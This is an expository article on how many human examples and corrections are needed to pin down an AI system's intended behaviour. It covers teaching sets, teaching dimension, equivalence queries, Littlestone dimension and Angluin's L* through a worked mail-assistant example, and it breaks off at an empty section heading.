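# How many human corrections it takes to specify an AI's behavior

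## What it means to specify behavior by correcting mistakes

Specifying behavior by correction means telling a machine what to do without writing out full instructions. The machine acts, a person points out a mistake and gives the right answer, and the machine changes its behavior. This repeats until the person has no more objections. Two branches of computer science have exact theorems about how long this can take, some of them decades old. In computational learning theory, which studies what a learner can infer from examples, the theorems give the number of examples and corrections needed to single out one rule among many. In the theory of software testing, they give the number of tests needed to expose every faulty version of a system. The theorems in both fields depend on assumptions about the person and the machine.

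Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), in *CEDAR*, taught an agent in the video game Minecraft to follow standing instructions such as "sleep at night". A language model judged which sequences of events fitted the instruction, a learning algorithm built a small explicit rule from those judgments, and a human supplied counterexamples where the rule went wrong. Sleeping at night took eight human counterexamples, mining only at night took five, and staying inside one forest took four. These numbers count only corrections, and knowing that a behavior is right can take far more checking. Chen and colleagues state that their formal guarantees hold for the rule the agent learned and do not certify that this rule captures the instruction.

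### A mail assistant

Suppose an assistant prepares email for its user and either sends each message or holds it for review. It decides based on 20 yes/no features, such as whether the recipient is in the user's address book, whether the user has read the draft, and whether the attachments have passed a virus scan. It can't distinguish two messages with the same values for all 20 features, so it can face 2^20 = 1,048,576 different situations.

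The *target* is the behavior the human intends, treated as a rule that gives the right output for every situation. Suppose this user wants a message sent exactly when the recipient is known, the draft has been read and the attachments have been scanned, regardless of the other 17 features. Under that rule, the assistant sends the message in 131,072 situations and holds it in the remaining 917,504. The user may never have put the rule into words. The definition assumes only that every situation has an answer the user would stand by, but that is already a strong assumption.

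The *candidate class* is the set of all behaviors the machine might end up with. Suppose the assistant can follow only rules of the form "send if every feature on this list is present". Each of the 20 features is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^20 possible lists, which happens to equal the number of situations in this example. Without this restriction, the assistant could follow any pattern of sends and holds. There would then be 2^1,048,576 candidates, a number more than 315,000 digits long, and knowing the right answer for one situation would not help predict the answer for any other.

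A *counterexample* is a situation where the machine's current behavior differs from the target, and a *correction* is a counterexample given to the machine with the right output. The *remaining candidates* are the members of the candidate class that agree with every example so far. Mitchell introduced this idea in *Version Spaces* (1977) for a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by eliminating every rule that conflicted with a new observation. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) writes the remaining candidates as H(Z) = {h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in Z}, where H is the candidate class and Z is the set of labeled examples.

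Three corrections show how the set shrinks. The assistant starts out as cautious as it can be, with all 20 features on its list.

1. It holds a message that has 12 of the 20 features, and the user says it should have gone out. None of the eight missing features can be on the right list, so only lists drawn from the other 12 survive. There are 2^12 = 4,096 of them.
2. The assistant now requires all 12. It holds a message that has only seven of them, and the user again says "send". Five more features drop out and 2^7 = 128 lists remain.
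3. The assistant now jumps to a much looser rule that also fits both examples, requiring only a known recipient and scanned attachments. It sends a message that has six of the seven features but that the user never read. The user says "hold". The one missing feature must therefore be on the list, and 64 candidates remain.

How many lists a correction rules out depends on which counterexample turns up. The third correction would have ruled out fewer if the message had also lacked two of the irrelevant features. The user's "hold" would then have shown only that at least one of three features matters, ruling out 16 of the 128 lists and leaving 112.

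The assistant in this story is a *consistent learner*, meaning that after each correction it adopts some candidate rule that agrees with all the examples so far. The definition doesn't specify which one, so it allows both the looser rule in step 3 and the assistant's earlier caution. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, require a set of examples to work for every consistent learner. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree beforehand on a code in which the choice of messages identifies the rule, regardless of the labels.

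Real agents do not always meet even this standard. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built 19 tasks from 32 very long transcripts of people working with coding agents, with 29 checks on preferences of the kind that users had already voiced as corrections. Across six models, agents with a memory tool called Mem0 violated 57.5% of the checks. Giving the model all the rules in plain language lowered this to 45%, and restating the relevant ones as scoped rules, with automatic checking while the agent worked, lowered it to about 30%. People who use such agents have to repeat corrections, and those repeats are not included in the number of corrections given by a theorem about consistent learners.

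### Three things "complete" can mean

People who call a specification complete may mean that the machine now behaves as intended in every situation, that the examples leave only one candidate behavior, or that the human is justified in saying the work is done. One of these can easily be true without the others.

After its third correction, the assistant has to choose among the 64 lists that fit the three examples. If it happens to choose the right one, it will never make another mistake. But a user who has seen only three messages has no grounds for declaring the job finished, because the other 63 lists also fit.

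A candidate class from Goldman and Kearns makes the gap as wide as possible. Suppose the assistant's possible behaviors are "always send" and, for each of the 1,048,576 situations, "send except in this one". The user wants everything sent, and the assistant starts out sending everything, so the user never has a correction to give. But each approval in a new situation rules out only one rival, the behavior that would have held that message. After ten such approvals, 1,048,566 rivals are left, and after a million, 48,576. The behavior is fully specified only once the user has checked every situation. Long before then, the user could reasonably believe that mistakes are rare, which is a weaker claim than that there are none.

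A behavior can also be fully specified and still be wrong. If what the user wants depends on something outside the 20 features, such as whether the recipient is on leave, the examples may single out one list, but that list will still make mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe this failure in their own system, where a missing feature can silently drop a clause of the instruction while the agent still passes its tests. A full specification can also be more than anyone needs. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define a complete specification as one that allows a single correct program, and remark that most specifications are partial and allow several. For example, a user who does not care what happens to messages without a subject line would accept more than one rule.

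Justification does not have to come from examples. If a user could look inside the assistant and read a list of three features, the user would know at once that it was the right list, provided they could say what the right list was.

### Corrections, checks and bits

There are at least three ways to measure the effort of specifying a behavior. The first is the number of corrections. The second is the number of *checks*, where a check means comparing the machine's output on one input with the intended one, whether or not the human finds a mistake. The third is the number of bits of information the human conveys, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates.

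The number of corrections can be far smaller than the number of checks. Goldman and Sloan (1994), in *The Power of Self-Directed Learning*, studied a learner that chooses the order of the situations, predicts the answer for each, and then hears the right one. They count only the wrong predictions. For rules like the mail assistant's, they proved that one wrong prediction is enough. The assistant asks about the situation with no features present, then the 20 situations with one feature, then the 190 with two, and so on, and predicts "hold" every time. The first time it is wrong, the features present are exactly the features on the list, because a shorter list would have caused a wrong prediction earlier.

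With the three-feature target, that single correction comes between the 212th check and the 1,351st. A ten-feature target would also take only one correction, but it would come between the 431,911th check and the 616,666th.

Asking the questions in a different order can reduce the number of checks but increase the number of corrections. Suppose the assistant asks only about the 20 situations in which exactly one feature is missing. The correct answer is "hold" if the missing feature is on the list and "send" if it is not, so 20 checks are enough to identify any list. But if the assistant predicts "send" each time, it will be wrong once for every feature on the list, so the ten-feature target will take ten corrections. A low number of corrections is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how much work the human did.

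Twenty checks is the best one can guarantee here. A yes/no question returns one bit, as Angluin (1988) puts it in *Queries and Concept Learning*. One of the two answers always leaves at least half of the candidates, so telling 2^20 lists apart can take 20 answers. An unexpected answer can rule out far more than half. The three corrections in the example above cut the candidates by factors of 256, 32 and 2, which is eight bits, five bits and one bit, leaving six of the original 20 bits undetermined.

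The human may not have to supply every bit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models specification effort as the information in the user's intent minus whatever the machine can infer from knowledge they already share. It counts verification effort separately, as at least some fixed fraction of the size of the machine's output. The model assumes this fraction, which depends on how much the human trusts the machine. Separating the two is still useful, because an assistant that guesses its user's wishes well needs fewer corrections, but the user may have as much to check as before.

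### Where the examples come from

The number of corrections needed depends on how the examples are chosen. One option is for the human to pick them. *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* (Goldman, Rivest and Schapire, 1993) models this as a helpful teacher who knows the target and orders the examples to reduce the learner's mistakes. The paper compares this with letting the learner, an adversary or chance determine the order. The *teaching dimension* of a class of targets is the smallest number of examples such a teacher needs to identify the hardest target in the class.

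Alternatively, the machine can ask about a particular input. Angluin gives the example of poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. The machine might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer would be no. Such questions are easy to answer when the cases are easy to make up, but some cases are hard to make up. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumors, where the machine might struggle to produce a realistic picture with just the features it wants to ask about.

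The machine can also propose a whole behavior, and the human can object. In the poker example, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher would reply with the twos and the jacks as a counterexample. Such a proposal is an *equivalence question*, which asks whether the machine's present behavior is exactly what the human wants. Deployed language models are corrected in a similar way. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) treats these questions as an abstraction of systems that developers release and then revise after users complain. The paper also considers users who flag an output as wrong without giving the right one. For the mail assistant this makes no difference, because "not send" can only mean "hold". If the assistant could also delete or forward a message,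 the complaint alone would not identify the right output.

Objecting to a proposal is harder than answering a question, because the human has to find the mistake. Angluin doubted that a human expert could be expected to answer equivalence questions correctly. Jha and Seshia distinguish a teacher who can certify that a proposal is correct from one who can only report having found no counterexample. Most people can usually do only the second. Goldman and Sloan count mistakes until the target is identified, whereas in the model of Braverman and colleagues the process ends when the users accept the proposal, which may still differ from the target.

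It remains unclear whether the exact counts from learning theory and testing theory bound the effort a real person must spend to pin down intended behavior, since the theorems assume consistent learners and teachers who make no errors. It is also unclear whether those counts show that a human search for mistakes must always stay incomplete. The mail assistant has a million situations and a more capable machine has vastly more, which suggests that it must, but testing theorists have constructed *complete test suites*, finite sets of tests in which every wrong system within an agreed range of faults fails at least one test.

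## The fewest examples that rule out every other behavior

In learning theory, a *teaching set* for a target behavior is a set of labeled examples that only the target, out of all the candidate behaviors, gets entirely right. A machine that picks a candidate fitting all the examples must therefore behave exactly as intended. The smallest teaching set may contain only one or two examples or every possible situation, depending on which other behaviors the machine might have adopted.

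### The definition and the lower bound

Let H be the candidate class and H(Z) the candidates that agree with every example in a set Z. Then Z is a teaching set for the target h if H(Z) = {h}. TD(h, H) denotes the size of the smallest such set, and the *teaching dimension* of the class is the value for its hardest member:

TD(H) = max { TD(h, H) : h in H }

According to *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015), three groups independently introduced teaching sets: Goldman and Kearns, Shinohara and Miyano, and Anthony and colleagues. Anthony's group called TD(h, H) the *specification number*. A user with one behavior in mind needs only as many examples as that behavior's specification number. The teaching dimension is the number of examples guaranteed to be enough for every possible user, whichever behavior they have in mind.

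No set of fewer than TD(H) correctly labeled examples can single out the hardest target. Let h be that target, and let Z be any such set. The target fits Z because the labels are correct. If no other candidate fitted Z, then Z would be a teaching set for h smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible. So some other candidate g also fits Z. A consistent learner may adopt g, and since g and h are different behaviors, the learner will then do the wrong thing in at least one situation.

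The proof holds no matter who picks the examples, which may be corrections, approvals or answers to the machine's own questions. The bound is on the number of examples, not mistakes. Goldman and Kearns show that the teaching dimension equals the number of wrong predictions that the unluckiest consistent learner makes under the best possible teacher. That learner guesses wrong on every example in the set. A luckier learner may need no corrections, but its user still has to give just as many approvals.

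### Four candidate classes

Suppose the mail assistant gives each message a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends it if the score is at or below some cutoff. To teach a cutoff of 37, the user needs two examples: a message scored 37 that is sent and one scored 38 that is not. Either example alone would leave other cutoffs possible. If the assistant instead sends only between certain hours and only when the message size is between two limits, six examples are enough. Goldman and Kearns prove that ranges on d quantities take 2 + 2d examples.

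These counts assume that scores come in steps. If a score could be any real number, no finite set of examples would work, because another cutoff would always fit between 37 and the lowest score the user has shown as held. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) uses this class of rules to show that ordinary teaching by examples can fail even when the rules are simple.

The target list of required features is again known recipient, read draft and scanned attachments. The user shows a message that has exactly these three features and says "send". That eliminates every list containing any of the other 17 features and leaves eight. The user then shows three more messages, each missing a different one of the three features, and says "hold" to each. This reduces the eight lists to four, then two, then one.

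Four examples is also the minimum for this target. A "hold" proves only that at least one of the missing features is on the list. If the user gave only two "hold" examples, a learner could pick one missing required feature from each and adopt a list of just those features, which would fit every example but let too much mail through. If the user never said "send", the learner could go on requiring all 20 features.

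Goldman and Kearns prove that specifying a list of r required features out of n takes min(r + 1, n) examples. If rules can also forbid features, it takes min(r + 2, n + 1), which is five for r = 3 and n = 20. Each feature can then be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. The extra example is a second "send" in which the three relevant features stay the same and the other 17 take the opposite value. The first send cuts the 3.5 billion rules to 1,048,576, the second cuts those to eight, and three holds eliminate the remaining seven incorrect rules. Because r depends on the target rule, the teaching dimension of the whole class is the formula's largest value, which is 20 for lists of required features and 21 if rules can also forbid features.

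In the exception class, the assistant either always sends or holds in exactly one situation. Specifying "always send" takes 1,048,576 examples, one for each rival, while specifying a rule with an exception takes only one example, the exception itself. No behavior in a class of this size could need more examples than "always send" does, because one example per rival is always enough. The teaching dimension therefore never exceeds the number of candidates minus one.

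Finally, the assistant might be able to follow any pattern of sends and holds. Specifying any target then takes an example for every situation, because if the user skipped one, a candidate that differs from the target only in that situation would also fit.

### The cost of "always" and "never"

All the difficulty in the exception class comes from "always send". Without it, every target in the class takes one example. Goldman and Kearns prove that this happens in every class that is as hard as its size allows. If the teaching dimension is |H| − 1, removing one particular candidate lowers it to 1. More generally, if the teaching dimension is at least |H| − k, removing one candidate lowers it to k or less. This is because nearly every example in that candidate's teaching set eliminates just one other candidate. If an example eliminates only g, almost all the other candidates agree with the hard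 one on it, so when g is the target, the same example rules out nearly all of them at once.

A user who can guarantee that there is exactly one exception can therefore finish in one step, and a user who can guarantee exactly ten can finish in ten. Showing that there are no exceptions takes a million checks.

The same is true of prohibitions. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) considers rules that require and forbid features, including the self-contradictory rule, which never sends anything. A rule that mentions all 20 features sends in exactly one situation, and there is one such rule for each situation. The teaching set for "never send" must rule out all of these, so it has to contain all 1,048,576 situations. Adding "never send" to the class raises its teaching dimension from 21 to over a million.

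A simple bound explains both results. If a rival behavior differs from the target in only one situation, the teaching set must include that situation. Rules such as "never forward a password" or "always ask before deleting" have rivals of this kind, each of which breaks the rule in a single situation. A few examples can certify such a rule only if something else has already excluded those rivals. In the class of lists, "always send" is the empty list, and one example of a message that has none of the 20 features and is still sent is enough to specify it. The exception class has only one more candidate than the class of lists, but specifying the same behavior there takes 1,048,576 examples. The numbers differ only because the user can assume different things about how the assistant can go wrong.

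### Comparison with the VC dimension

The best-known measure of how hard a class is to learn is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*. A set of situations is *shattered* if, for every possible pattern of answers to those situations, some candidate gives that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. It determines, up to factors that depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, how many randomly drawn examples a learner needs to be approximately right with high probability.

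The VC dimension is 20 for lists of required features and 1 for the exception class. Each of the 2^20 lists gives a different pattern of answers on the 20 situations with exactly one feature missing, so every possible pattern occurs. In the exception class, no candidate holds two messages, so the pattern "hold, hold" never occurs on any pair of situations.

| Candidate class | Number of candidates | Examples for the hardest target | VC dimension |
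|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on a score from 0 to 100 | 102 | 2 | 1 |
| Lists of required features | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
| "Always send", or one exception | 1,048,577 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Any rule at all | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The third row shows that the teaching dimension can be very large even when the VC dimension is only 1. An assistant in that class handles almost all mail correctly long before the examples rule out every behavior except "always send". The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. For example, a class could have 1,024 candidates, each with a situation in which it alone answers "send", plus ten more situations in which each candidate's answers spell out its own number in binary. Those ten situations are shattered, so the VC dimension is 10, but one well-chosen example identifies any candidate.

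So neither measure alone bounds the other, but Goldman and Kearns give an upper bound on the teaching dimension that uses both the VC dimension d and the size of the class |H|. The teaching dimension is at most d + |H| − 2^d. This bound is exact for the last three rows of the table. For the cutoffs it gives 101, but the teaching dimension is 2, so the bound can also be nearly useless.

### Short rules with huge teaching sets

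Users often want a rule with alternatives, such as "send if the recipient is known, the draft has been read and the attachments have been scanned, or if the message is an automatic reply to a colleague". This rule joins two lists, with five features in total, by "or". Goldman and Kearns show that k lists with ℓ features in total take at most ℓ + k examples, so seven are enough here. The result holds only if the learner knows k in advance, because examples can force it to add another list but can't limit how many it uses.

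*On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) studies monotone formulas, which combine features with "and" and "or", nested in any arrangement, without "not". It proves that the teaching dimension of this class grows exponentially with the number of features, even if the length of the formulas grows only polynomially. Some rules are therefore short enough for a person to write down but would take far too many examples to single out.

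Even a small teaching set may be hard to find. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest one is equivalent to the *minimum set cover* problem. Each situation "covers" the rivals that give a different answer from the target there, and the user wants the fewest situations that together cover every rival. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the input. It stays hard even if no more than three candidates say "send" in any one situation.

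An obvious shortcut is to keep picking the situation that eliminates the most remaining rivals. Chvátal proved that the number of examples this takes is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, or at most about 14 times the minimum for a million rivals. But it requires a list of the rivals, which users rarely have. A compact description of the class sometimes makes the list unnecessary. For example, when each behavior in the class is a list of required features, the four-example recipe above is easy to follow for any target. But Servedio proved that when messages must pass two separate weighted-score cutoffs, computing even the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard. Jha and Seshia reach a similar result for software that writes programs from examples. The teaching dimension measures the smallest number of examples that identify the right program, but minimizing the number of queries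 is NP-hard.

### What the lower bound assumes

The bound assumes that the target behavior is in the candidate class, that every label is correct, that the person supplies only labels, and that the learner may pick any candidate consistent with those labels.

A well-chosen class reduces the number of examples needed, but a target outside the class can undo that reduction. *Extended teaching dimension*, which *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) attributes to work by Hegedűs, measures how many examples it takes to narrow the class to at most one candidate for any target, inside the class or outside it. Suppose a developer has built the assistant on the assumption that there is exactly one exception. The teaching dimension is then 1, which saves about a million examples if the assumption is true. If the user wants everything sent, two candidates will still remain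 after 1,048,574 approvals, and only the last situation will reveal that no candidate is right.

Wrong labels do the most damage when the teaching set is small, because a small set has no redundancy. If the user in the four-example lesson above says "send" by mistake to the message nobody had read, exactly one list still fits the examples. That list requires only a known recipient and scanned attachments, so the AI would send unread drafts. The examples don't contradict each other, so they don't reveal the mistake.

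The bound applies only when the user gives no feedback except labels. It doesn't cover a user who could name the three features and would therefore need no examples.

Theorists have worked most on the assumption that the learner chooses arbitrarily among the rules that fit the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) lists this assumption among the classic theory's limitations, because real learning algorithms favor some of those rules over others. A teacher who knows which ones the learner favors can use fewer examples.

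### Collusion, and learners that expect help

Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every consistent learner because a code between teacher and learner would otherwise make the question trivial. The user and the mail assistant could number its lists and situations, then let message number 5,000 stand for list number 5,000. Zilles and colleagues add that, in practice, a human teacher may not represent rules the way the machine does, so the two might have no common numbering.

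Most of the literature excludes such codes with a condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The examples must have true labels, and a learner that identifies the target from some set of examples must still identify it after seeing more true examples. The numbering scheme fails this condition because a second message would point to a second list. The condition is natural for a machine that people correct, since users keep reacting after the machine has got things right, and another true answer shouldn't make it change to a wrong behavior.

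Within this condition, a cooperative learner can still need far fewer examples. In *recursive teaching*, one of the models that Zilles and colleagues developed, the user and the learner both sort the candidates by how easy they are to teach. They find the candidates with the smallest teaching sets, set those aside, work out new teaching sets for the rest, and repeat. In the exception class, the rules with an exception are set aside first because each needs only one example. That leaves only "always send", which needs no example. The learner takes the absence of a "hold" to mean that there is no exception, since a helpful user would have shown it. The largest number of examples needed for any target falls from 1,048,576 to 1.

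The number of examples needed drops similarly for rules that require some features and forbid others. If "never send" is included as a possible rule, the recursive teaching dimension is 2, however many features there are. The user shows two sent messages that agree on the relevant features and differ on all the others, and the learner adopts the most restrictive rule that fits both. A person would conclude roughly the same thing from two examples picked by someone trying to be helpful.

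Gao and colleagues generalized the idea to *preference-based teaching*. The learner ranks the candidates and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples, so the teacher can ignore every candidate ranked below the target. The best possible ranking requires the same number of examples as recursive teaching for finite classes, but can require far fewer for infinite ones. A cutoff on a real-valued score takes one example if the learner prefers the lowest cutoff that fits. Cutoffs on a weighted sum of features take at most six examples, no matter how many features there are. A particular training method can have a similar effect. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) reports that two examples are enough to teach a cutoff to a learner that minimizes a regularized error.

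These figures assume the ranking that suits the teacher best, and another reasonable-looking ranking may not help. Suppose the mail assistant always adopts the longest list of required features that fits the examples. A single sent message with exactly the required features then teaches any target. If the assistant prefers the shortest list, it needs a separate "hold" example for each required feature, so a list of all 20 features takes 20 examples, as many as with no preference. Yet favoring short descriptions is a standard bias in learning algorithms, and *The teaching complexity of erasing pattern languages with bounded variable frequency* (2019) gives it as its example of a preference ordering.

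A user also has to know the ranking to benefit from it. After a day without corrections, the assistant may have settled on "always send" because it treats silence as approval, or it may be following a rule whose one exception hasn't come up. A user who doesn't know which kind of learner it is can't tell without checking. This problem is severe with trained neural networks, because they have strong preferences that nobody wrote down.

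### How far cooperation can go

Of all the teaching schemes that meet the Goldman–Mathias condition, the one in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) needs the fewest examples. Two candidates *clash* if each fits the other's teaching set, and the scheme requires only that no two candidates clash.

This is the limit because if two candidates clashed, the examples for both, put together, would be true of both. The learner would have to keep its answer in each case, and so give two different answers to the same examples. If no two candidates clash, the learner can look for a candidate that fits everything it has seen and whose own teaching set is among the examples. Only one candidate can meet both conditions, so the learner never has to choose.

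Suppose the assistant sends mail only during two consecutive quarters of the day, which gives four possible rules. The user teaches a rule by showing one message sent in the earlier of its two quarters. A message sent in the morning fits both "night and morning" and "morning and afternoon", but the user would have taught "night and morning" with a message sent at night, so one example is enough. An ordinary teaching set needs two. Even with the best ranking of the rules, the lowest-ranked rule needs two examples, because any single example leaves two rules possible and the assistant would choose the higher-ranked one.

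Nobody has found a class in which non-clashing teaching needs more examples than the VC dimension. Whether one exists was still an open question in October 2026, when *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) settled it for one family of classes. In this family, the situations are the points of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each candidate's answer is "yes" for one point and its direct neighbors. Two examples always suffice, where earlier work had needed up to five, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-hard.

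Recursive teaching can need more examples than the VC dimension. The smallest class in which this happens has ten rules on five situations, a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3. The best proven upper limit on the recursive teaching dimension is quadratic in the VC dimension. *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2026) lists whether a linear limit holds as a big open problem. A linear limit would mean that any class easy to learn from random examples is also fairly easy to teach to a learner that expects help.

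If the assistant can follow any rule at all, cooperation helps little. Even the best ranking requires an example for every situation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that non-clashing teaching requires examples for half of them, or 524,288 for the mail assistant. The lower bound comes from pairs of rules that differ in just one situation. At least one rule in each pair must have that situation in its teaching set, so the teaching sets contain, on average, at least half the situations.

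Simon and Telle note that some recent papers drop the Goldman–Mathias condition, on the grounds that it is unnatural in certain applications. Without it, the user and the assistant can agree on any code in which the labels are true and different rules get different sets of examples. For the unrestricted class, Simon and Telle's results imply that the hardest rule will still take about 22% of all situations, or roughly 230,000 messages. With fewer messages, there are not enough different sets of labeled examples to give every rule its own.

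## How many corrections are needed when the machine proposes and the human objects

Teaching sets assume a person who plans the lesson. Most people who correct a machine do something easier: they look at what it does and object when they see a mistake. Angluin's equivalence questions turn this into a procedure with a definite number of steps. Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021), in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, write it as a loop:

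1. The machine picks one of the remaining candidates and proposes it.
2. If the proposal matches the target in every situation, the human says "yes" and the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the human says "no" and gives a counterexample with the right output.
4. The machine discards every candidate that gets this example wrong and returns to step 1.

The count includes only the counterexamples, not the final "yes". Each counterexample rules out at least the behavior just proposed, so a machine with finitely many candidates eventually finishes. But for the mail assistant's lists of required features, this guarantee alone would allow over a million corrections. A better guarantee depends on which behaviors the machine proposes.

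### Halving the candidates

Suppose that for every situation, the machine proposes an answer that at least half of its remaining candidates give. If the human objects to one of these answers, every candidate that gives it is eliminated. After k corrections, at most |H|/2^k candidates remain. The target is always among them, so 2^k can't exceed |H|, and k is at most log2 |H|.

If a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of 20 features, there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 possible rules. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 31.7, so the user never has to give more than 31 corrections.

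In this case the voting needs fewer corrections than its guarantee allows. For any given message, only about one rule in 3,300 would send it, so the assistant's first proposal is "never send". The first correction must be a message that should have been sent. It leaves 1,048,576 rules, each made up of some of the 20 conditions that this message meets. If ties count as "hold", the majority now holds every message that fails even one of those conditions. Each later correction is therefore another message that should have been sent, and it removes at least one of the 20 conditions, so there are at most 21 corrections in total.

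The majority's behavior need not be one of the candidates. Suppose the assistant knows that it should send everything except in exactly one situation. The vote produces "always send", which isn't a candidate, and a single correction reveals the exception. If the assistant may propose only candidates, it has to guess an exception each time. If it guesses situation 5 and the exception is situation 9, the proposal is wrong in both situations. A user who points to situation 9 reveals the exception, but one who says that the message in situation 5 should have been sent eliminates only that guess. With objections of the second kind, the process can take 1,048,575 corrections. The halving bound applies only to a machine that can propose behaviors outside the set of candidates.

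### The exact worst case

Halving gives an upper limit on the number of corrections, and the exact number is the *Littlestone dimension*. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) defines this as the smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee not to exceed, whatever the target and the situations that come up. This learner predicts the answer for one situation at a time. A proposed behavior is a full table of such predictions, and a counterexample is a wrong entry in it, so the number of corrections equals the number of mistakes.

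An equivalent definition uses a *mistake tree*. Each node is a situation with two branches, "send" and "hold", and every path from top to bottom must fit some candidate. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. An adversarial user could walk down the tree and declare each of the machine's answers wrong, and some candidate would still fit everything the user had said. So if there is a complete tree of depth d, no machine can guarantee fewer than d mistakes.

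A machine can also limit itself to d mistakes. For each situation, it splits the remaining candidates into those that answer "send" and those that answer "hold", and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under a new node would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates by at least one.

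For cutoffs on a score from 0 to 100, the dimension is 6. There are 102 possible cutoffs, and an unhelpful user can make the assistant search the range by halves. Two well-chosen examples identify any cutoff, so a user who merely objects may give three times as many examples as one who plans ahead. Lists of required features have dimension 20. If rules can also forbid features, the dimension is 21, so the procedure above is the best possible. A tree of that depth starts with the message that has all 20 features. As long as the answer is "hold", it continues through the 20 messages that are each missing exactly one feature. A "send" to the first message leaves 20 conditions undecided, a "send" to any later one leaves 19, and each undecided condition can lead to another mistake.

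A machine can limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension, d, only if it can survey all its remaining candidates. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) describes work by Kozachinskiy and Steifer on learners that can only ask for some candidate that fits the examples so far, much as a training run produces one model that fits its data. They found a learner that makes at most on the order of 256^d mistakes and proved a lower bound of 3^d, so such a machine may need exponentially more corrections than d.

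### How much the choice of counterexample matters

The Littlestone dimension measures the worst case, in which every objection is the least helpful one possible. Suppose the assistant starts with all 20 features on its list of required features and the user wants only three. If each correction is a message that lacks just one of the unnecessary features still on the list, the user has to give 17 corrections. A single message with exactly the three required features would remove all 17 unnecessary ones at once. If the counterexamples are random and every situation is equally likely, each one removes about half of the unnecessary features still on the list, and the user gives between four and five corrections on average.

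Kumar and colleagues make this comparison for three classes of rules, and include a teacher who says "no" without giving a counterexample.

| Candidate class | "No" alone | Least helpful counterexamples | Random counterexamples | Most helpful counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cutoff on one of d scores with n levels each | d(n + 1) | d + log(n + 1) | log d | 1 |
| Lists of required features, out of n | 2^n | n | n | 1 |
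| A range on each of d scores with n levels | (n(n + 1))^d | d log(n + 1) | d | 2 |

The entries under the first three kinds of teacher are lower bounds, up to a constant factor, on the number of corrections the best learner needs. The entries under the most helpful teacher are exact for a learner that ranks its candidates in a suitable fixed order.

The random entry for lists seems to conflict with the average of four to five corrections because Kumar and colleagues derive the random entries from the VC dimension, which gives a bound for situations drawn at random from an unfavorable set. If the user only sees messages with exactly one feature missing, for example, each correction settles only one feature, and the number of corrections grows in proportion to n. How much the machine learns from corrections of random mistakes therefore depends on where it is used.

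The order of the proposals matters too. With 20 scores and 100 levels, there are 2,020 possible cutoff rules. A machine that proposes them in no particular order may need roughly one correction per rule if the objections are unhelpful. Angluin and Dohrn's learner, which takes all earlier counterexamples into account, needs on the order of log2 2,020, or about 11, corrections when the objections are random. Either machine needs only two corrections when the objections are as helpful as possible.

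### Behavior that depends on history

Many intended behaviors depend on what has happened before. A *finite automaton* is a simple model of such behavior. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as events occur, and produces a definite output in each state.

Automata can be very hard to learn from objections alone. Kumar and colleagues cite Angluin's 1990 result that, with unhelpful counterexamples, the number of corrections can grow exponentially with the number of states. For certain families of targets, every automaton the machine may propose has a flaw whose correction eliminates only a tiny share of the remaining candidates, much as when the mail assistant has to guess its one exception. A majority vote among the candidates would avoid this. There are at most 20^40 × 2^20 automata with 20 states and two kinds of event, so halving would take at most 192 corrections. But the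 majority's behavior may require a far larger automaton than the machine is allowed to propose. Random counterexamples also avoid the exponential growth, with an expected number of corrections on the order of s log s for s states.

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) solves the problem by also letting the machine ask about particular sequences of events. Suppose an assistant may delete old mail only if the last two backups both succeeded.

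1. The assistant asks whether it may delete when there have been no backups, after one success, and after one failure. The answer is "no" each time, so it proposes "never delete".
2. The user objects that it may delete after two successes.
3. The assistant asks about a success followed by a failure (no), three successes (yes), and two successes followed by a failure (no).
4. "No backups" and "one success" have both led to "no". But one more success leads to "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second, so the two must be different states.
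5. Four more questions settle what an extra success does to the other histories. The assistant then proposes an automaton with three states, and the user says "yes".

This took one correction and ten answers to questions. For an automaton with s states, L* takes at most s − 1 corrections, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of kinds of event and the length of the longest counterexample. A 20-state behavior takes at most 19 corrections but could take thousands of answers.

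### A theorem about program synthesis, and where it fails

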